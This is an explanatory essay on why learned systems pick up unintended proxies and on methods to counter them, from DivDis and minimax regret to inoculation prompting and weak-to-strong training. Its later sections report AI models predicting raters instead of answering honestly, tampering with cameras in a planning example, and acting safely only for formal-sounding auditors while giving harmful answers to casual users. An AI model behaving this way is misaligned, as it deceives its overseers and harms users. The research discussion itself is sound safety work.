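Rebalancing and Just Train Twice both need at least a few exceptions in the training set, such as birds on an unusual background. If every bird stood on its usual background, a dataset for sorting birds would contain exactly the same pictures and labels as a dataset for sorting habitats. Both are reasonable tasks, but a learning procedure that receives only the dataset cannot distinguish them. If it reliably learns to sort birds, it will fail whenever somebody wants to sort habitats.

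Information about whether the label refers to the bird or the background has to come from outside the original training data. Pretraining on many labelled objects may lead a network to favour the bird, but this relies on a guess that people usually care about objects. A labelled picture in which the bird and background suggest different labels, or a person who can say what the label means, provides the information more directly.

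In 2022, Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn proposed DivDis, a method that needs very little of this information. It trains one network with several final layers, each of which must fit the labelled data. The network also receives unlabelled examples from the conditions in which people will use it, and training pushes the final layers to produce different outputs on those examples. A person then labels a few of the examples on which the outputs differ most, and the developers keep the final layer whose outputs best match those labels. If one layer classifies by the bird and another by the background, one correctly labelled image of a waterbird on land is enough to choose between them.

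The designers need unlabelled examples in which the cue disagrees with the target, but they don't need to know the cue in advance. The intended rule must also be among those the network learns. With many cues, the final layers could differ in ways unrelated to birds.

Stuart Armstrong's proposal of *concept extrapolation* applies similar reasoning to an AI system's goals. When features that occurred together in training no longer do, the system should work out several ways to extend its goal to the new situation, then ask a person or act cautiously. In CoinRun, a cautious agent could satisfy both possible goals by touching the coin on its way to the end of the level. An agent can't always do this, because two goals can require incompatible actions.

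### Training agents on their worst levels

Designers of a simulated environment can often create the missing examples themselves, but they may not know which ones matter. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to search for them in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. An agent's *regret* on a level is the best possible return there minus the return it actually gets:

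*G*(π; θ) = max<sub>π′</sub> *V*(π′; θ) − *V*(π; θ),

where π is the agent's policy, θ the level and *V* the expected return. Ordinary training maximises average return. Minimax regret training instead has an adversary choose levels where the agent's regret is high, and trains the agent on those.

Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the coin is somewhere other than the end in 1% of training levels. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best possible could leave it with the wrong goal. An adversary would choose levels from that 1%, where the agent's regret could be close to 1.

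Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if an agent comes within ε of the minimax optimum, its return is within ε of the best possible under any mix of the available levels. In theory, then, the agent need not lose performance on ordinary levels. The designers don't have to know the proxy goal, but they need a simulator that can produce levels where the proxy and true goals differ, and a reward that is correct on those levels. The guarantee therefore covers goal misgeneralization but not specification gaming.

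The researchers tested this with a simulated mouse that had to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the minimax regret methods taught the mouse to find the cheese when only 1% of levels had it elsewhere, and some succeeded with even fewer.

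The adversaries did not always succeed. An adversary has to estimate the best possible return, usually from the highest return the agent has achieved so far. In a maze with keys and chests, the agent rarely did well by chance on the levels that mattered, so the adversary underestimated the agent's regret on them. The more flexible of the two adversaries then did worse than ordinary training. When it was given the true best return, it worked in all three mazes, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the two goals. When no training level separated them, it worked only if it could create such levels by editing others.

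### Asking for the unwanted trait

Language models often pick up an unwanted trait along with a wanted one during fine-tuning. Inoculation prompting, which limited the spread of misconduct in Anthropic's experiments on cheating, can also separate the two traits. Developers tell the model in the training examples to show the unwanted trait, then leave out that instruction when people use the model.

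In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. An instruction to use capitals instead suppressed the capitals but not the Spanish.

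Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it express hostile views on unrelated subjects. In one experiment, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this, and the models still learned to write insecure code. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention any fault had no such effect.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. This resembles gradient starvation, but here the effect is useful. Once the model can predict the Spanish from the instruction, the remaining error is too small to teach it to speak Spanish by default.

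Inoculation requires developers to be able to name the unwanted trait, and the training can still leave traces of it. After inoculation, telling a model that it writes insecure code could bring back the broader misconduct. The instruction to respond in Spanish also made GPT-4.1 worse at learning to write in capital letters, though this did not happen with a smaller Qwen model.

*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Helena Casademunt and co-workers proposed in 2025, changes the network's activations instead of its instructions. Developers look for directions in the activations that correspond to unwanted concepts and remove them throughout fine-tuning, so that the model has to learn the task without them. In tests with insecure code, this cut misaligned answers about tenfold without reducing performance on the training task. Developers don't need to change the data, but they do have to find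 the right directions and recognise what each one represents. Attempts to remove agreement from reward models showed that an unwanted concept may share its direction with a useful one.

### Training on ties

A proposal called *tie training* is meant to work even for cues that nobody can name. It applies to models that learn from comparisons between two answers. Its developers proved that, under simplifying assumptions, such training gives some weight to features that merely correlate with quality, however much data there is. Their remedy is to add pairs of equally good answers and choose the "winner" at random, or include each pair twice with opposite winners. If *m* is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, the loss for a pair included both ways is

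−ln σ(*m*) − ln σ(−*m*).

This is 2.25 when *m* is 2 and reaches its minimum of 1.39 when *m* is 0. Features that determine quality already give both answers the same total, so training mainly shrinks the weight on whatever else differs between them.

The developers tested this by fine-tuning a small Llama model to recommend hotels. Price, location, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better, but in the training data, details such as lobby size and street number were almost perfectly correlated with the correct choice.

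| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties, similar irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties, very different irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Adding the ties barely reduced accuracy while the correlation held. Both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, but the more varied ones helped more when the correlation reversed, so extra data alone can't explain the improvement. However, the hotels were artificial, the model had only about a billion parameters, and the theory assumes that training only changes the weights on a fixed set of features.

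Developers also need a reliable judge of when two answers are equally good. A judge swayed by flattery might rate a flattering answer as equal to a more accurate one, and training on that pair would teach the model that flattery can make up for mistakes.

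## Will a more capable model learn the concept that was meant?

A large pretrained model may have much of the information that ordinary labels lack, because it was trained on text and images about nearly everything people care about. Some researchers therefore expect the problem to shrink as models improve, but others expect better models to learn the unwanted proxy more accurately.

### Smiles and molecular smiley faces

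In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the built-in values of more intelligent machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligent system would recognise expressions better than people do and would not make such an obvious mistake.

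Yudkowsky explained in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories* why examples would not rule out the mistake. Suppose the training data consist of smiles labelled positive, and frowns, cats, boats and cars labelled negative. A concept that includes molecular smiley faces fits these labels as well as one that excludes them. There are 2<sup>65,536</sup> possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2 to the power of that number of ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. No realistic set of examples could eliminate all but one. What a system learns therefore depends on its *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others.

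The problem so far is underspecification, which Yudkowsky illustrated with the story of the tank detector. But he also argued that "smile", as Hibbard meant it, is an "unnatural category", whose boundary depends on human values. Hibbard would exclude the molecular faces because he doesn't want a machine to make them. Someone sorting paintings would count the Mona Lisa as smiling, although she is only paint. New technology also creates cases that nobody considered when labelling the examples. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece contain no information about whether it is right to switch off a patient's life support, because life support didn't exist then.

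In Zack M. Davis's dialogue *And all the shoggoths merely players*, an optimist and a pessimist argue about such claims. The optimist replies that if counting possible rules were a sound argument, networks should always overfit, because far more rules fit only the training data than fit new examples as well. Yet networks don't always overfit. In one experiment, a small network learned to add numbers modulo a prime, which works like adding hours on a clock. It was trained on only some of the possible sums, but it learned to arrange the numbers in a circle, a method that also solved the rest. Training evidently favours some rules very strongly. The pessimist answers that, unlike arithmetic, messier tasks may not have a single correct solution.

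Yudkowsky thought that even a perfect concept of a smile would not be enough, because a powerful system with smiles as its goal could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. That would be specification gaming, since Hibbard wanted people to be happy and the smile was only a proxy.

### Predicting the person who labels

According to a summary in the comments on Davis's dialogue, Paul Christiano's 2015 essay *Two Kinds of Generalization* compares two ways a system could label videos. It could predict the label a person would give, or it could connect videos with descriptions in roughly the way a person's brain does. The two methods agree on ordinary videos. But if a video consists of text offering the person $100 to label it an apple, a system that predicts the person's label might answer "apple".

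Christiano returned to this in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, where he imagines training an AI system to answer questions, using only those that people can answer reliably. He hopes it would learn the *intended policy*, which is to report honestly what it has worked out. It might instead learn an *instrumental policy* of giving whatever answer scores well, for instance by predicting what a person would say. The difference would show up on questions that people can't answer.

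He gives two reasons to worry. First, a system that already predicts people for other purposes can reuse that ability to predict the labeller, whereas honest reporting may require it to learn how to translate its internal representations into words. Second, if the labels contain predictable errors, predicting the labeller's answers scores better than answering correctly. To see how this depends on the kind of error, suppose there are 1,000 training questions and people get either none or 30 of them wrong.

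| Errors in the labels | Labels that honest answers match | Labels that the best prediction of the labeller matches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 random slips | 970 | 970 |
| 30 common misconceptions | 970 | 1,000 |

When labellers have misconceptions, a model can score better by predicting their labels than by predicting the truth, but only if it is capable enough to work out what people get wrong. Greater capability therefore increases the advantage of learning the proxy. When the labels are perfect, the proxy and the intended concept score equally well, so which one the model learns depends on its inductive bias.

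Davis's optimist points out that networks can learn despite many wrong labels. Suppose a handwritten digit receives its correct label 10 times and a label chosen at random from all ten digits 200 times. It then has the correct label about 30 times and each wrong one about 20 times. About 86% of its labels are wrong, but the correct label is still the most common, so a network that predicts the most common label is right. Networks trained on data like this still classify digits well.

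However, those errors are random. Commenters on the dialogue looked at a version of the experiment in which the errors favoured one wrong label. Accuracy was near 90% when the correct label was slightly more common than the wrong one, and fell to about 50% when they were equally common. The commenters disagreed about how far this applies to human feedback, but it is consistent with the table. A network can average out random errors, but it will learn a mistake that most labellers make.

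### Concepts that a model learns anyway

The case for optimism rests on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text or images before anyone gives it labels for a particular task. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth argues that models trained this way will tend to develop many of the same concepts as people. He calls a concept a *natural abstraction* if it summarises the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. The exact positions of the molecules in a tree make no predictable difference to anything distant, because noise swamps their effects. The concept "tree" leaves out these positions and keeps what helps to predict other trees. Such a summary is useful to a system with limited capacity, and many networks do have a simple internal representation of trees, sometimes a single neuron.

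Wentworth thought that human values might be similar, and gave a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would represent them simply. Developers could then train such a system on imperfect labels, and it might score well by using the representation of values it already had, "as a proxy for our proxy" in Wentworth's words. The labels would have to be good enough to indicate human values but too noisy for the system to learn how people produced them, and he was not sure any labels would meet both conditions.

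Even if models did represent values simply, he gave this route only a 10–20% chance of success. Multiplying that by the 70% chance that they do gives 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%, which he halved for the long term. He thought the main danger was that developers would keep whichever systems appeared to work.

Choosing among neighbouring concepts is also difficult. A model that predicts people well will represent what they value, what they say they value, and what a labeller would approve of. If the labels come from people's statements or approval, the last two concepts will fit the labels better than the first.

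### Knowing what was meant and acting on it

Today's language models can readily explain that Hibbard would not want molecular smiley faces. Some critics of Yudkowsky's essay consider this a refutation, because the models have learned the supposedly unlearnable category. His defenders reply that a model trained to give answers people like would give the same answer whatever its goals were. Both sides can accept that the model contains the information, but they disagree about whether that information would control what the model does.

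Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a case where a more capable model would not learn the intended concept. A model predicts what cameras will show after various actions, and a planning program picks the actions whose predicted pictures look best. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model may represent the tampering to predict the pictures correctly, but the planner chooses actions using only the predicted pictures.

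Davis's pessimist argues that a language model can predict what kind people say without being kind, just as an actress can play a drunk without being drunk. The optimist replies that when GPT-4 writes the code someone asked for, nothing suggests a separate actor with her own plans, and the simplest explanation is that training produced the behaviour directly. The pessimist expects this to change as systems get better at searching for ways to achieve goals, since the search could use a model of kind people without being governed by it.

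The optimist and the pessimist also draw different lessons from CoinRun. The optimist argues that running to the end of the level made sense because the coin had always been there, and that moving it in a few training levels corrected the agent. The pessimist asks whether anyone would have predicted that failure beforehand. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether testing will reveal failures while they are still harmless, so that developers can correct them one by one.

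A commenter on the pessimist's side listed failures that would stay hidden, such as repeating a falsehood the raters believe or supplying citations they never check. An experiment can't detect these if the same raters judge its results. *What does it mean for correct operation to rely on transfer learning* notes that developers can compare a system's predicted pictures of paperclips with real ones, but that this reveals little about what it would build if it used the same concept to make as many paperclips as possible. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Joe Carlsmith considers the most fundamental difficulty to be that developers need AI systems to reject catastrophic options but can't safely test whether they will.

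In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith suggests that an AI system's motives might be safe without matching human ones exactly. He compares them to image classifiers, which misclassify adversarial examples that wouldn't fool a person but can still be reliable enough for practical use, even on unfamiliar pictures. He still thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on inexact motives being safe in systems smarter than people.

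### Causal confusion

Another argument against relying on scale concerns *causal confusion*, in which a model mistakes something that accompanies an outcome for its cause. Suppose people in shorts buy ice cream 90% of the time on sunny days and 25% of the time on other days, but the data omit the weather. In a place where half the days on which people wear shorts are sunny, people in shorts buy ice cream 57.5% of the time. In a place where 80% of those days are sunny, they buy it 77% of the time. Pooling data from many places produces an average that may be right for none of them, and collecting more data in the same way doesn't help.

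Mistaking a correlation for a cause matters more when a model chooses actions. A shop that made this mistake might hand out shorts to sell ice cream, because people wearing shorts buy more of it. Pretraining mostly uses existing data, so the model isn't trained on the results of its own actions.

One reply is that a large model can often infer the missing fact. For example, mentions of sunscreen or a location could reveal the weather. Pretraining data also include much writing about cause and effect, and people also learn most of their science by reading. Developers can then train the model further on the results of its own actions.

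Proponents of the argument reply that further training may just replace old correlations with new ones. They think causal confusion is more likely to stop a model from *reasoning with* human concepts than from understanding them. A model might correctly explain that wearing shorts doesn't cause ice cream sales and still rely on a similar correlation when making a decision.

### What the views predict

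The table sets out what each view would lead one to expect.

| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Examples can't fix a category that depends on values | Systems extend the category wrongly to cases unlike the examples | Systems act correctly in new cases that nobody labelled |
| Better models predict the labeller | Better models copy predictable errors more closely | Better models correct those errors despite training on them |
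| Natural abstractions | Different networks develop similar, simple representations of a concept | Networks predict well using concepts that differ widely |
| Failures follow from the training data | A few varied counterexamples correct the behaviour | Failures persist in new conditions despite such examples |
| Causal confusion | Larger models still fail when hidden conditions change or when they have to act | Larger models handle both without training on their own actions |

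A language model's explanation of what Hibbard meant bears on natural abstractions, but says little about the predictions that concern actions.

### Do stronger models copy their teachers' mistakes?

Researchers need more accurate answers than the labellers' to find out whether a model has copied the labellers' mistakes. In 2023, OpenAI researchers trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones, then scored the strong models against the correct answers. The strong models were generally more accurate than the weaker models that had supplied their labels.

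In the comments on Davis's dialogue, a critic used rough readings from the study's charts to estimate how much copying remained. On the language tasks, the teacher was right about 60% of the time. A typical student agreed with it in 90% of those cases and in 70% of the cases where the teacher was wrong. With two possible answers, the student's error rate is

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 70% = 6% + 28% = 34%.

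On this reading, most of the student's errors came from copying the teacher. Another commenter objected that some questions are hard for both models, so a student trained on correct labels would have got some of the same ones wrong. Larger students repeated fewer of the teacher's errors, which is evidence against the simplest version of Christiano's worry. But when the teacher's errors were easy to predict, the students copied many of them. Size therefore seems to help much less with predictable errors, the kind that worried Christiano, than with errors that have no simple pattern.

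### Are larger models less dependent on known cues?

Early evidence suggested that pretraining helps models learn from exceptions but doesn't remove the need for them. In 2020, Lifu Tu and colleagues found that pretrained language models such as BERT were more robust to misleading cues because they learned more from the few training examples where those cues were wrong. When such examples were scarce, the pretrained models did as badly as models without pretraining. Larger recent models do much better on HANS, even without fine-tuning.

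For images, much of the evidence comes from CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports how OpenAI's original CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs, did on Waterbirds:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbird | 90.5% | 99.1% |

CLIP's worst score is about as low as that of an ordinary network trained on the skewed Waterbirds pictures. A modified version called CLIPpy depended less on the background despite learning from only 12 million image-text pairs, so the amount of data was not the deciding factor.

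In 2024, Wang and colleagues built a harder test, CounterAnimal, from photographs shared on the nature app iNaturalist. *SwordBench* (2026) describes the test as covering 45 kinds of animal against common backgrounds and uncommon ones, such as grass for polar bears. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) shows that every CLIP model in the original study lost more than five percentage points on the uncommon backgrounds.

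Later work indicates that the backgrounds can't fully explain these gaps. For two of the models, the gaps stayed at about 10 and 6 points when the researchers masked out the backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the gaps to differences in viewpoint and size, and to confusion between similar animals. CounterAnimal is therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut than it first appeared, though it still shows that the models did worse on less typical photographs.

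Larger models do seem less likely to be misled by cues that researchers have identified. *From What to How* (2025) examined CLIP's internal components and found more than 220 failures, including spurious correlations and confusion over words with two meanings, such as "crane". Larger versions of CLIP were consistently better at telling real members of a class from misleading images. Learning from captions made CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, but much worse at handling ambiguous words and text in images.

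How developers adapt a pretrained model also matters. *Belief-Sim* (2026) trained Llama, Qwen and Mistral models to predict how susceptible different groups of people are to misinformation. When the researchers trained only the output layer, removing a shortcut feature changed almost none of the models' answers. When they trained all of Qwen, removing the feature changed 11% of its answers on one dataset. This supports the view that pretrained models already contain useful concepts, and suggests that further training can make them rely more on shortcuts.

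### When a model can tell its tasks apart

Experiments from July 2026 show how a model can keep an ability and stop using it. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prefixed multiple-choice questions with either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to imitate two characters. Alice answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions, while Bob does the opposite. After training, the model answered as each character about half the time.

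The researchers then used reinforcement learning on A questions alone, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, and accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were the same. The model was now answering as Alice, and training on B instead made it answer as Bob.

They explain this with a simplified model in which training adjusts only how often each policy appears. Policy *i* has a probability *w*<sub>i</sub> proportional to e<sup>η<sub>i</sub></sup>, and gradient ascent on the average reward changes η<sub>i</sub> at a rate of

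*w*<sub>i</sub>(*r*<sub>i</sub> − *R*),

where *r*<sub>i</sub> is the policy's average reward on the training tasks and *R* is the average over all policies. What a policy does on other tasks never enters the formula.

In another experiment, the labels were years, and each character answered questions up to a certain year and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions made the model answer those, and further training on 2026 questions made it answer those too, but its accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. Regular retraining, the usual defence for a spam filter, fixed only the failures it covered.

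With a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, accuracy on the untrained type of question again fell to zero. But the researchers had planted the policies, and none of them answered every kind of question, so reinforcement learning had no generally helpful policy to select. Barzdukas and colleagues present the result as proof that such failures can occur, and it doesn't show how often they would arise naturally. It is still a reason not to assume that a model will use an ability everywhere because it used it in training.

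IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a less artificial cue. Researchers led by Pin-Yu Chen trained language models with reinforcement learning in environments with deliberate loopholes. In one, harmful and harmless prompts came in different writing styles, and the models learned to use style as a cue for when to behave safely. An auditor who writes formally could then see only refusals, while a user who writes casually, with typos, gets harmful answers.

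Across the IBM experiments, models exploited loopholes more often as they became more capable, while also improving at the intended tasks. This supports the pessimist's expectation that better learners find better proxies. The optimist can reply that the failures followed from the training data, because the researchers had put the loopholes there. Chen recommends balanced data, environments without hidden correlations and tests under varied conditions, but developers still have to work out which conditions to vary.
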